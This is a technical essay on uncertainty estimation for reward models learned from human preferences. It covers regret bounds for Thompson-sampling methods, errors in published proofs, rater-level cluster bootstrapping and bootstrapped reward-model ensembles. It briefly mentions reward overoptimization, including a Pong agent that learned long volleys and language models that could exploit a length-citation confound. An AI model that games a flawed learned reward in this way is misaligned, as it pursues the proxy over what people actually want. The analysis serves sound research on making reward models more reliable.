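The standard analysis of Thompson sampling, by Russo and Van Roy (2016), relates regret to information. Define the information ratio of a round as the squared expected regret divided by the information the round provides about which output is best. Hao and colleagues reproduce the proof that for Thompson sampling with K outputs this ratio is at most K. The expected regret of a round is therefore at most √(K × information gained). All rounds together cannot provide more information than the initial uncertainty about the best output, which is at most ln K. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, total regret is then at most

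√(T K ln K)

With 10 outputs and 100 rounds, the defaults in the warmPref-PS experiments, the bound is 48. It is called prior-free because it holds whatever the learner knows at the start.

To show the benefit of offline data, Hao and colleagues introduce an informative set, a set of outputs computed from the offline data that contains the best output with probability at least 1 − ε. If the set has u members on average, regret is at most

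√(T u (ln u + ε ln(K/ε))) + C₁Tε

where C₁ bounds the expected difference between the highest and lowest reward. A set that is much smaller than K and rarely misses the best output gives a much lower bound. The learner never has to compute the set, which exists only for the proof.

### The warmPref-PS bound at its own settings

Agnihotri and colleagues apply this result to preferences. Their informative set contains every output that won at least one offline comparison, plus every output that never appeared. Let μ_min be the lowest probability with which any output is drawn for a comparison, and define

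Δ = min(1, ln(Tβ)/β) and α = √(2 ln(2√d T)) / λ

f̃₁ = [1 − 1/(1 + exp(β(Δ + α − KΔ)))]^N + (1 − μ_min)^(2N), and f₁ = f̃₁ + 1/T

f₂ = the smaller of K and (KΔ)² + (NK/(Tβ)) × (1 + exp(KΔ − βα))^(−N) + 2/T

Here d is the number of features, f₁ bounds the probability that the set misses the best output, and f₂ is meant to bound its average size. The theorem states that the Bayesian regret of warmPref-PS is at most

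√(T f₂ (ln f₂ + f₁ ln(K/f₁))) + 2√(2 ln K) × T × (f̃₁ + 1/T)

The paper's default experiment has K = 10, d = 4, N = 20, T = 100, β = 10 and λ = 100, with all outputs equally likely to appear. Then Δ = 0.69 and (KΔ)² = 47.7, far above the cap of 10, so f₂ = 10. The first part of f̃₁ is practically zero and the second is 0.9^40, or 0.015. The square root is 49.5 and the remaining term is 10.6, for a total of about 60. This is worse than the prior-free bound of 48, which also applies to this algorithm and needs no offline data.

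| β | N | f₂ | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 10 | unlimited | 10 | 53 |
| 25 | 20 | 9.8 | 59 |
| 31 | 20 | 6.7 | 48 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.87 | 12 |

For the default rater, no amount of offline data brings this bound below the prior-free one. The size term starts to fall only when β reaches about 25, and the total drops below 48 at about β = 31. When two outputs' rewards differ by 0.1, a rater with β = 10 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a rater with β = 31 picks it 96% of the time.

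The average size of 0.87 in the last row of the table is a deeper problem. Every comparison has a winner, so the informative set always contains at least one output and its average size cannot be below 1. As β grows, f₂ approaches 2/T, or 0.02, and before that the expression under the square root becomes negative. In Hao and colleagues' version for demonstrations, the corresponding limit is just above 1, as it should be.

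An expert who picks from the whole menu keeps picking the few best actions, so the set of chosen actions shrinks as the expert improves. When outputs are compared in random pairs, the set contains every output that has won at least once, and a poor output wins whenever it is paired with a worse one. With 20 comparisons among ten outputs, even a perfect rater leaves 7.3 outputs in the set on average. More data make the set larger, because eventually every output except the worst has won a comparison. The paper's appendix prints a different formula for f₂ that would give a set size of 2.4 and a regret bound of 26 at the default settings, but 2.4 is also too small to be correct.

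For a perfect rater, the argument can be repaired by using a different set, made up of the outputs that have never lost a comparison, including those that never appeared in one. This set always contains the best output, so ε = 0. With 20 comparisons it has 2.9 members on average, and Hao and colleagues' general result gives a bound of about 17. With more comparisons, the set shrinks towards the best output alone and the bound towards zero. Agnihotri and colleagues use this set elsewhere in their appendix to work out how many comparisons are enough to identify the best output. The set needs modification for a rater who makes mistakes, because one mistaken judgement against the best output would eliminate it.

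Their result on the number of comparisons is also conservative. For a perfect rater and ten equally likely outputs, it requires K² ln K / ε comparisons, or about 4,600 for 95% confidence. Seeing each of the 45 pairs once is enough, and a direct calculation shows that 337 comparisons achieve this with 95% probability. The result is loose because the proof uses Markov's inequality, which takes into account only the mean of the waiting time.

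### Why the bounds do not cover the bootstrap

All of these results assume that the learner draws from the exact posterior. Their proofs rely on probability matching, which means that Thompson sampling chooses each output with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is best. Bootstrapped draws have this property only approximately. In the first-round example, B has a 5% posterior probability of being better, but a learner using Bernoulli(0.5) weights chooses B 11% of the time and has an expected regret of 0.08 instead of 0.05.

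The mismatch is larger with very few comparisons, as in the earlier example with only one. This extra exploration isn't necessarily disastrous, since online scores soon correct it, but a proof would have to bound the reward lost to it.

### The PSPL bound

In the trajectory setting, the aim is to find a good policy by the end of training, regardless of the reward lost along the way. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore use simple regret, the expected difference in reward between the best policy and the one the learner finally returns. PSPL samples two models per episode, a method that comes from a variant called top-two Thompson sampling.

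Their analysis starts from a bound on the probability that the rater prefers the worse of two trajectories. As printed, it is

exp(−βB√(2 ln(2√d N))/λ − βΔ_min) + 1/N

where B limits the size of a trajectory's feature vector and Δ_min is the smallest true reward gap among the N offline pairs. This cannot be right, because the bound falls as the rater becomes less knowledgeable. Take β = 10 and N = 1,000, with B = 1, d = 4 and a smallest gap near zero. A rater with λ = 50 then has an error bound of 44%, and one with λ = 1 has a bound of 0.1%, although any rater errs about half the time on a pair that is nearly tied.

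The proof contains a sign error. It correctly bounds the rater's error about the reward by B√(2 ln(2√d N))/λ with high probability, and this error can cancel part of the true gap. In the next line the two quantities should therefore have opposite signs, and the result should be

exp(βB√(2 ln(2√d N))/λ − βΔ_min) + 1/N

The corrected bound rises as λ falls, but it is also much weaker. With λ = 50 and the other values above, it is below 1 only if the smallest gap exceeds about 0.08. A thousand random pairs will usually include some with smaller gaps, and the smallest gap shrinks as the dataset grows.

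The main theorem inherits this problem and adds another. It multiplies the squared regret bound by

δ₂ = 2 exp(−N(1 + γ)²) + exp(−N(1 − γ)³/4)

where γ is the rater's error bound. The first term falls as γ rises, so a worse rater makes it smaller. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the count in the proof gives 2 exp(−N(1 − 3γ)²/4) instead, which holds only when γ is below one third. The claim that regret falls exponentially with the size of the dataset therefore depends on an error rate that the corrected lemma does not guarantee.

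Without help from the offline data, the online part of the bound is proportional to √(S²AH³/K), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and K now the number of episodes. This kind of rate is standard, but the constants are large. With 6 states, 2 actions, 20 steps per episode and 95% confidence in each of the proof's steps, the bound takes about 25,000 episodes to drop below 20, the most that any policy could lose. The evidence for these algorithms therefore comes from their experiments.

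### Experiments with demonstrations

Hao and colleagues gave their learner 10 expert demonstrations and then 1,000 online rounds, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Their most useful baseline is a partially informed learner that sees the same demonstrations but assumes the expert chose at random, so it learns only from the recorded rewards. The fully informed learner also treats the expert's choices as evidence about the reward.

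The partially informed learner had only slightly lower regret than one without demonstrations, while the informed learner's regret was much lower. Both used the same data, so the difference comes from modelling how the expert chooses. The informed learner still had the lowest regret when it assumed the wrong λ, and when the simulated expert followed a different choice rule.

These results apply only loosely to preferences. A choice among ten actions can provide up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, while a comparison provides at most one. Demonstrations also come with scores.

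Hao and colleagues also tested the bootstrap itself by comparing it, for a reward with two coordinates, with Thompson sampling that used nearly exact draws from a grid version of the posterior. This is the most direct check in the three papers because it holds the decision rule fixed and changes only the sampler. However, it measures regret, which depends mainly on how often a draw ranks the wrong action first. Two samplers can make this error equally often and still give intervals of different widths for a reward difference. Two dimensions are also an easy case, since even a small dataset covers most directions.

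### Experiments with offline preferences

The warmPref-PS experiments use synthetic data with the default settings given earlier, with results averaged over five runs. In the main tests, the simulated rater follows exactly the model that the algorithm assumes, with the same β and λ. Agnihotri and colleagues compare Bootstrapped warmPref-PS with ordinary Thompson sampling, LinTS (an established version of Thompson sampling for linear rewards) and a hybrid version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, and the hybrid adds online exploration by occasionally choosing at random.

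Regret fell as the rater became more deliberate or more knowledgeable, and as the dataset grew. With five comparisons from a rater with β = 5, regret was 25 to 50% lower. A gain that large from five labels is not implausible over 100 rounds, since much of a learner's regret comes from its early mistakes.

Five runs leave considerable uncertainty about these averages. The plots show a band of one standard deviation around each mean, but a 95% confidence interval for the mean of five runs extends 1.24 standard deviations either way. With the 100 runs that Hao and colleagues used, it would extend only 0.2 standard deviations.

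The choice of baselines limits the conclusion more. Ordinary Thompson sampling and LinTS ignore the offline comparisons, so beating them shows that the comparisons contain useful information, but not that bootstrapping is a good way to extract it. Agnihotri and colleagues considered fitting a reward model to the preferences and converting its output into artificial scores for a standard algorithm, but rejected this as an unfair comparison. A simpler alternative that avoids the conversion is to approximate the offline posterior with a Gaussian by the Laplace method, then update it with each new score by an exact formula. This needs one optimisation instead of one per round, and comparing against it would show whether random reweighting adds anything.

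They also tested what happens when the algorithm's assumptions about the rater are wrong:

| Test | Actual rater | What the algorithm assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledgeability | λ = 1,000 | other values of λ |
| Wrong deliberateness | β = 10 | other values of β |
| Different choice rule | always picks the output they believe better | logistic choices |
| Unknown deliberateness | λ = 10,000 | β estimated from the data |

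In the first two tests, regret rose with the size of the error but stayed below that of the baselines. The algorithm also outperformed the baselines in the other two tests, although it did worse with an estimated β than with the known value.

Much of this robustness comes from the online scores. If the assumed β or λ is too low, the learner gives the comparisons too little weight and behaves more like ordinary Thompson sampling, which is one of the baselines. Overestimating them is riskier because it makes the learner too confident at the start, but each new score reduces the influence of the comparisons. A purely offline reward model gets no new scores, so a wrong β would permanently distort its error bars. These tests therefore don't show that the same sampler is robust offline.

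The test with unknown β is weaker than it looks because the entropy estimate hardly depends on the rater. Good performance with this estimate is mostly further evidence that using a wrong β has little effect on regret.

### Experiments with trajectories

Agnihotri and colleagues tested PSPL on two standard control problems. In RiverSwim, an agent can collect a small reward at the near end or swim against a current to reach a large one. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Learners that explore too little do poorly on both. The plots again average five runs, and the direct test against other algorithms uses 1,000 offline comparisons from a rater with β = 10 and λ = 50.

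Of the two main baselines, Logistic Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (LPbRL) starts without the offline data because its paper does not specify how to include them, while Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) uses them to initialise its models of rewards and transitions. PSPL had lower regret than both, and its regret fell as the rater's competence and the number of comparisons increased.

The comparison with DPS is more informative than those in the warmPref-PS paper because both PSPL and DPS have the offline data. However, PSPL is also given the rater's competence, and the two use different models of preference. Running PSPL with exact or nearly exact posterior draws would separate the effect of the rater model from that of the bootstrap.

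The final experiment is the only one in the three papers with real human preferences. It uses the Pick-a-Pic image preferences, which cover about 35,000 prompts. The image generator starts from random noise and refines it step by step, and Agnihotri and colleagues treat the whole sequence of steps as a trajectory. They leave out LPbRL because its computation grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. For the example prompts they show, PSPL's images received higher final rewards than those of DPS over five runs. However, a simulated expert supplies the online labels and a reward function scores the results, so the experiment doesn't test whether people prefer PSPL's images.

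### What regret leaves open about calibration

All three papers report measures of decision quality, which do not establish whether a 95% interval from the bootstrapped samples contains the true reward difference 95% of the time. Good decisions are weak evidence of such coverage, because a learner may do better over a short horizon with a posterior that is too narrow. For example, PSPL's performance-tuned weights give too small a spread.

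The size of the miscalibration follows from the Gaussian approximation used earlier, with data precision I, prior precision P, and random weights of mean m and variance v. Averaged over rewards drawn from the prior and data drawn from the assumed rater model, the squared distance between the true gap and the centre of the samples is

(m²I + P) / (mI + P)²

The samples' variance is still (vI + P) / (mI + P)². The two are equal when v = m², the earlier condition c = 1. Exponential and Bernoulli(0.5) weights satisfy this condition, but PSPL's weights do not. With P = 1 and I = 4.2 (the information in the 14-of-20 example), a nominal 95% interval would contain the true gap 92% of the time with Bernoulli(0.6) weights and 85% with Bernoulli(0.75). With unlimited comparisons, these figures fall to the 89% and 74% found earlier for refits without a prior.

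An experimenter could check this easily in simulation, where the true reward is known. They would draw a reward from the prior, simulate a dataset, compute a few hundred perturbed minimisers, and record whether the central 95% of the resulting reward gaps contains the true gap for each pair of outputs. Repeating this for several hundred simulated datasets would estimate the actual coverage, including in sparse datasets where the Gaussian approximation is poor.

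A full test would check coverage and also compare the samples with a reference posterior for the same dataset, because the Bernoulli(0.5) samples can pass a coverage test and still differ from the posterior. Their centre is too close to the prior mean, but their extra width compensates for this on average. Hao and colleagues' grid already provides a reference posterior in two dimensions.

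## What resampling the comparisons cannot show

So far, the case for resampling has rested mostly on large-sample formulas. The argument behind them is that the recorded comparisons represent all the comparisons raters might have made. Randomly reweighting them then imitates collecting a new dataset, so the spread of the refitted reward models measures our uncertainty about the reward. This works well when the labels are mixed, the pairs are varied and there are many raters, but many preference datasets fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

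### Unanimous labels

Suppose raters compare A with B ten times and choose A every time. That is good evidence that A is better, but weak evidence about how much better, since even a win probability of 0.74 would produce ten straight wins one time in twenty. Resampling misses this uncertainty because every resample also consists entirely of wins for A. Without a prior, the estimated reward gap therefore diverges in every refit, and the fitted win probability is always 1.

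With β = 1 and a standard normal prior on the gap, the refits are finite, and the minimum satisfies

W / (1 + e^θ) = θ − θ′

where W is the total weight on the ten wins and θ′ is the random prior draw used in perturbed-loss sampling, or zero if the prior term stays fixed. Exponential weights give W a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.2. The true posterior is proportional to σ(θ)^10 × e^(−θ²/2), which is easy to integrate numerically:

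| Method | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, no prior | infinite | – | – |
| Exponential weights, fixed prior | 1.60 | 0.22 | 1.15 to 2.01 |
| Exponential weights, random prior draws | 1.64 | 0.50 | 0.68 to 2.66 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.63 | 0.65 | 0.36 to 2.91 |
| Posterior, by numerical integration | 1.71 | 0.66 | 0.49 to 3.08 |

A developer who bootstraps a reward model trained with ordinary weight decay gets the fixed-prior version, whose spread is a third of what it should be. The bootstrap refits vary only as much as if A had won between 5 and 17 comparisons without a loss.

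Random prior draws recover most of the missing spread, but the result is still about a quarter too narrow because the two matrices in the sandwich formula differ. The curvature H is 1.37, but G is only 0.27 because there were no upsets. To first order, the variance of the refits is (G + 1)/(H + 1)², so their standard deviation is about 0.48, close to the exact 0.50. More data of the same kind makes the mismatch worse. If A won 100 of 100, the same approximation would give the refits a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the posterior.

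Unanimity is common in a reward model with many features. If the feature differences dᵢ are linearly independent, some weight vector gives the preferred output the higher reward in every recorded pair, whatever the labels. This can happen whenever there are at least as many features as comparisons, for example with 4,096 embedding features and 2,000 comparisons. Every unpenalised refit then diverges, as in the example with ten wins.

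Rubin anticipated this problem when he asked whether it is reasonable to assume that all possible distinct values have been observed, a question quoted in *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference*. *Beyond Objective Priors for the Bayesian Bootstrap Analysis of Survey Data* cites his remark that Efron's bootstrap relies on the same assumption. In the example, nobody has observed a win for B, so every simulated population gives it probability zero.

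Assuming that unobserved values cannot occur often does little harm. *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference* tests this assumption on 1,000 samples of 40 family incomes from a population of 648. Nominal 95% intervals from Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap contained the true mean 92.7% of the time, compared with 93.3% for Efron's bootstrap. Spreading a small amount of prior weight over unobserved incomes made the intervals slightly longer and their coverage slightly worse. But the mean of 40 varied incomes depends little on the unobserved values, whereas the log-odds of a unanimous comparison depend almost entirely on how likely the unobserved outcome is.

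One remedy is to add imaginary comparisons, or pseudo-data. Suppose A and B receive 2.5 imaginary wins each. This corresponds to a prior on the gap with a standard deviation of 0.99, nearly as wide as the standard normal but with heavier tails. The total weight on A's wins is then distributed as Gamma(12.5) and the weight on B's as Gamma(2.5), so the refitted gap has a mean of 1.78 and a standard deviation of 0.76. For a single pair, these refits are exact draws from the posterior under that prior.

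Hjort's version of the Bayesian bootstrap, in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, draws new imaginary observations for each resample. Each of the n + a observations in a resample comes from the prior guess with probability a/(n + a) and otherwise from the recorded data. With a = 5 and a prior guess that gives B even odds, each of the 15 draws is a win for B with probability 1/6. About 6.5% of the resamples contain no win for B and still produce an infinite gap, so the method also needs a penalty.

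Choosing which imaginary pairs to add is harder for language-model outputs. Five comparisons along each of 4,096 features would add more than 20,000 imaginary pairs to only 2,000 real ones. The size of the difference within each pair also matters, because doubling it from one unit of a feature to two would halve the prior standard deviation of that feature's weight. Pseudo-data let ordinary training software use a prior, but someone still has to choose that prior.

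### Missing comparisons

In the earlier dataset, where both answers in every pair have the same number of citations, the citation weight does not affect the loss. Randomly reweighting the comparisons therefore cannot change its estimate, so any spread in that estimate must come from something other than the reweighting.

The table below shows the standard deviation of that weight, and of the reward gap between two new answers that differ only by three citations:

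| How the refits are made | Citation weight | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| No prior, always the same starting point | 0 | 0 |
| No prior, random starting weights with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fixed N(0,1) prior, trained to convergence | 0 | 0 |
| Random draws from the N(0,1) prior | 1 | 3 |
| Posterior | 1 | 3 |

Two of these procedures give zero uncertainty for the citation weight, even though there are no data on it. With random starting points the refits differ, but the size of the differences depends only on how the programmer initialised the weights. A fixed prior removes these differences, because the penalty pulls the citation weight to zero in every refit.

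Features that always vary together cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. Suppose longer answers in the dataset always have more citations in the same proportion, so that each pair differs by one unit of length and one unit of citations. Raters choose the longer answer in 1,400 of 2,000 comparisons. The data determine the sum of the two weights, but not how to divide it between them. With a fixed N(0,1) prior on each weight, every refit divides the sum equally, so the refits agree closely on a length weight of 0.42 ± 0.02. The posterior gives 0.42 ± 0.71, because the true weights might be 0.85 and 0, or 0 and 0.85.

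Optimising a language model against this reward could easily produce long answers without citations. The refits would assign similar values to the extra length, even though no rater has judged length on its own.

Random prior draws give the right spread in both examples, and random prior functions apply a similar idea to neural networks. But in a direction the comparisons don't cover, the refits only reproduce the prior. If the analyst doubles the prior's standard deviation, the error bar on the three-citation gap doubles from 3 to 6, and nothing in the dataset shows which error bar is better.

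For a linear reward, an analyst can at least find out where this happens. Let d be the difference in features between two new outputs. Using the Gaussian approximation, the analyst compares

dᵀ(H + Σ₀⁻¹)⁻¹d with dᵀΣ₀d

The ratio is the posterior variance of the reward gap divided by its prior variance. A ratio of 1 means the comparisons have not reduced uncertainty about the gap, as in the citation example. For length alone the ratio is about one half, and more comparisons of the same kind could never bring it below that. A single comparison between a long and a short answer with the same number of citations would start to separate the weights on length and citations. This check is less reliable for a neural reward model, because the network learns its features during training and may leave out features that matter to raters.

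### Many labels from few raters

Refitting with a separate random weight on each comparison imitates collecting new data only if the comparisons are independent. Labels from the same rater usually are not, because that rater's errors and tastes affect all of them. Suppose five raters each compare A with B 20 times, and A wins 19, 17, 14, 11 and 9 times. A wins 70 of the 100 comparisons, so the estimated gap is again 0.85. If all 100 labels were independent, the standard error would be 0.22. But one rater chose A almost every time and another chose it less than half the time, so a new group of five could easily give a different total.

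The cluster bootstrap handles this by reweighting whole groups of comparisons. With raters as the groups, it works as follows:

1. Draw one random weight for each rater, either an exponential number or the number of times the rater appears in a draw of J raters with replacement, where J is the number of raters.
2. Apply that weight to all of the rater's comparisons.
3. Refit the reward model, record the result and repeat with new weights.

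The general rule for random weighting suggests this procedure. *Perturbing the minimand resampling with Gamma(1,1) random variables* (2007) describes a method by Jin and others that multiplies each independent subject's contribution by a random number with mean 1 and variance 1, and shows that the Bayesian bootstrap is a special case. If all of a rater's labels share an error, the rater is the independent subject.

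In the sandwich formula, only the middle matrix changes. It becomes

G = Σⱼ sⱼsⱼᵀ, where sⱼ is the sum of the gradients from rater j's comparisons

In the example, apart from its sign, each rater's sum is the number of wins minus the expected 14. The sums are 5, 3, 0, −3 and −5, and their squares add up to 68. With H = 21, the standard error is √68/21, or 0.39. The 100 labels are about as informative as 31 independent ones.

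| Resampling unit | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons within each rater | 0.20 | 0.46 to 1.24 |
| All comparisons singly | 0.22 | 0.42 to 1.27 |
| Raters | 0.39 | 0.08 to 1.62 |
| Raters, corrected for there being only five | 0.44 | −0.37 to 2.07 |

The first row covers the case where the same five raters judge the pair again. A developer who wants a reward for a wider population needs to account for the variation between raters.

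The correction in the last row is large because five raters give only a rough estimate of how much raters differ. It multiplies the standard error by √(5/4) and replaces the interval's usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.78, from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The interval now includes zero, so these data do not establish that the wider population prefers A. Drawing more bootstrap samples would not help, since there are only 126 different resamples of five raters. With one rater, the cluster bootstrap gives no spread, because changing the weight on the entire dataset does not move the minimum.

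An alternative is to model each rater's error, as in the perturbed loss that Agnihotri and colleagues describe, which has a separate vector ϑⱼ for each rater. In that loss, the random weights should stay on single comparisons, because the random draw ϑⱼ′ already supplies the rater's error. This method works even with one rater, but it bases the size of the error on the rater's assumed knowledgeability, whereas the cluster bootstrap estimates it from disagreement between raters.

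*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) tested three such models on simulated raters who compared equally good items. At the 99% level, Crowd-BT and BBQ wrongly found a difference slightly less often than the intended 1% of the time, and Bayes-BT did so about 0.1% of the time. This is an easy test of dependence, though. If the simulated raters differ only in reliability, they all choose at random between equally good items, and no rater has a leaning that persists from one label to the next.

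### Choosing the unit in practice

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much dependence between judgements can matter with real raters. Seven annotators each judged 20 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair by GPT-5, in its automatic reasoning setting, and the other by GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-5's story in 60% of the 140 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from 52% to 68%, which excludes an even split. The study's logistic model, which includes random effects for both annotators and pairs, gives an interval from 43.4% to 77.5%. That interval is about twice as wide, so the 140 judgements give roughly the precision of 32 independent ones.

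The study also uses cluster bootstraps over pairs and over annotators as sensitivity checks. Annotators varied more than pairs in 12 of its 18 model fits, so resampling only the pairs would often have missed the larger source of variation. Its data are comparisons between systems, not training data for a reward model, but the same arithmetic applies to any reward difference that depends on a few raters.

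*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, fits a Bradley-Terry model to 2,696 votes on six video models. It computes intervals from 1,000 resamples of single votes, which treats the votes as independent even though they come from only seven annotators. Each annotator cast about 385 votes, and roughly 128 of those would involve any given model. If an annotator's votes for or against the same model had a correlation of 0.01, the variance would rise by a factor of about 1 + 127 × 0.01, or 2.3, and the correct interval would be about 50% wider. The benchmark already treats three models as tied because their intervals overlap, and wider intervals might add others to that group.

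More often, studies group the data by the material that raters judge. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) resamples prompts 5,000 times in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset with several annotators per item, to test whether strong judgements by some annotators predict agreement by another. Grouping by prompt makes sense for reward models in general, because comparisons of answers to one prompt often share an answer. For example, a rater who ranks four answers produces six comparisons, which are far from independent.

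Prompt resampling keeps the raters fixed. *Video2World* (2026) says this about its own intervals, which come from resampling source videos while the same three raters supply all 243 judgements. The three agreed on the direction of preference in only 31 of 81 comparisons, so a different group might well have ranked the systems differently. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, also uses three annotators, whose agreement was modest, and suggests that majority votes and resampling cases partly absorb the disagreement. Resampling cases can show how much the result depends on which proposals the annotators saw, but not how other annotators would have voted.

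When both raters and prompts matter, the analyst can draw an exponential weight for each rater and each prompt, then weight each comparison by the product of its rater's and prompt's weights. Two comparisons then have correlated weights if they share a rater or a prompt. But the product has a variance of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so the bootstrap counts the variance from noise in individual choices three times. The intervals therefore tend to be too wide, especially when that noise is the main source of uncertainty.

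All of these methods require the analyst to know which labels belong together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that rater identities are not reliably available in RLHF datasets. Prompts are part of the text, so an analyst without rater identities can still resample by prompt, but should treat the resulting interval as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

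Even with complete rater identities, resampling raters cannot reveal an error that all of them share, because that error, whatever its cause, is in every cluster and every refit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference ranking.

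Resampling by annotation vendor or by version of the instructions could reveal such an error if it differed between those groups. But most datasets have only a few vendors or versions, and with two groups the t multiplier is 12.7. The developer would learn more from an experiment that gives the same pairs to raters under different instructions or conditions and measures how much the rewards change.

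## Bootstrapped ensembles of neural reward models

When the reward model is a large neural network, each refit is a full training run, so developers train only a handful of models instead of hundreds. They call this group an ensemble and measure uncertainty by how much its members disagree. Although the procedure looks the same as before, much of the argument that linked the spread of refits to a posterior no longer applies.

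### A few members and three reasons to disagree

A developer usually starts from a pretrained language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains the model on comparisons. Each member of a bootstrapped ensemble minimises the same weighted log-loss as the earlier refits, with its own random weights on the comparisons.

Published ensembles typically have three to ten members. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. If the members' rewards are normally distributed, their standard deviation falls between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true value 95% of the time. Five members can reveal large differences in uncertainty between outputs, but they are too few for a reliable 95% interval.

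A neural network's loss is not convex, so two training runs on identical data can produce different reward functions. Ensemble members may therefore disagree because of their data weights, the random initialisation of their new layers, or the order of the comparisons in training. Order matters because training often stops after a few passes through the data, well before the network converges.

The sandwich formula accounts only for variation from the data weights, and it assumes that all refits stay near one minimum. Initialisation and data order also affect which reward function training picks among those that fit the comparisons about equally well. The resulting disagreement can indicate epistemic uncertainty, especially for unfamiliar outputs, but its size depends on the scale of the network's initial weights, as in the citation example. To separate these sources, an experimenter could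 train a model for every combination of several sets of data weights and several random seeds, then compare the variation across data weights with that across seeds.

### The first bootstrapped reward models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They used an ensemble of three reward models and trained each on as many comparisons as the dataset contained, drawn with replacement, as in Efron's bootstrap. Before averaging the models' rewards, they normalized each model's output to mean zero and a fixed standard deviation. This removes the arbitrary constants in the rewards, but also any differences in their overall scale.

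"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used disagreement among the reward models in its ensemble to choose new comparisons. It generated ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent raters the ones on which the models' predictions varied most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The paper also tested a single reward model, but with randomly chosen pairs, and it did not compare models trained on resampled data with models each trained on all the data. The experiments therefore cannot show whether resampling helped.

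One of their tests resembles offline learning because it used only comparisons gathered at the start of training. Agents trained this way performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced very long volleys. Averaging several reward models did not prevent this.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, applied the method to language models, using a dataset with 92,858 training comparisons of summaries. For each ensemble member, they used a separate random final layer and gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability. These are the doubled Bernoulli(0.5) weights described earlier, which have the right mean and variance for a linear reward.

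They had the learner select 4,096 comparisons to be labeled, each from 16 random candidates. Selecting the comparison on which the ensemble members disagreed most was no better than selecting at random, and neither was Thompson sampling with a randomly chosen member. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, which is possible because they mostly reflect the noise in individual choices.

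A second experiment measured the epistemic part directly. Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and sampled artificial labels from them. They then trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data and compared the members' disagreement on each pair with the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Bootstrapping raised it slightly, but not significantly.

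They conclude that the uncertainty estimates are poor. The correlation alone is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because even a perfect standard deviation predicts only the typical size of an error. If every error were normally distributed with exactly the stated standard deviation, and that standard deviation were within a factor of 1.5 of the typical one for two thirds of pairs, the rank correlation would be only about 0.38. The correlation would also rise with more ensemble members, because the variance estimate would become less noisy. Dividing each error by its stated standard deviation would better test whether the spread has the right size.

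The active-learning result supports their pessimism, although they note that random selection may be a strong baseline on a task as narrow as judging summaries. They suggest the result occurs because all ensemble members start from the same pretrained model and remain too similar.

### The case against resampling

The next two major studies, which appeared in 2023 and at conferences in 2024, varied only the random seeds. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five ensemble members on the same data, varying the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They decided against training each member on less data because doing so increases validation loss and reduces performance.

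Each member of a bootstrapped ensemble sees only about 63% of the distinct comparisons. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) examined whether this loss of distinct examples explains the weak results of bootstrapped deep networks. Even after adjusting for it, they found no benefit from bootstrapping over simpler ensembles.

Keeping every comparison with exponential weights does not avoid the cost. A standard measure of how much data a weighted fit uses is

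(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ² ≈ n / (1 + c²)

where c is again the standard deviation of a weight divided by its mean. Any scheme with c = 1, the value that gives the right spread, therefore leaves each member with the equivalent of half the data. For a linear reward this is harmless, because the refits average out close to the original fit. A neural network also has to learn its features from the reweighted data, and averaging several weaker networks need not reproduce a stronger one.

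Exponential weights may also barely change the result when a large network fits every training label perfectly, because it would do so under any set of positive weights. Weights of zero still matter because they remove comparisons entirely.

### Random prior functions

The case for resampling is stronger when each member also has its own random prior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed a way to do this for neural networks in 2018. Member k computes its reward as

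r_k(output) = f_k(output) + p_k(output)

where p_k is a randomly initialised network that never changes, and f_k is a network trained so that the sum fits the comparisons. Near the data, f_k learns to cancel the effect of p_k. Far from the data nothing forces it to, so the members keep disagreeing there.

For a linear reward, this is exactly the random prior draw in perturbed-loss sampling. If f_k has weights θ and p_k has weights θ′, their sum has weights w = θ + θ′, so a quadratic penalty on θ penalizes the distance between w and θ′.

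The earlier one-dimensional approximation shows why data weights and prior draws complement each other. The table gives the standard deviation of a reward gap across members, with a standard normal prior and exponential data weights:

| What varies between members | No comparisons | 14 wins of 20 | 1,400 wins of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data weights only, fixed prior | 0 | 0.39 | 0.049 |
| Prior draws only | 1 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
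| Both | 1 | 0.44 | 0.049 |
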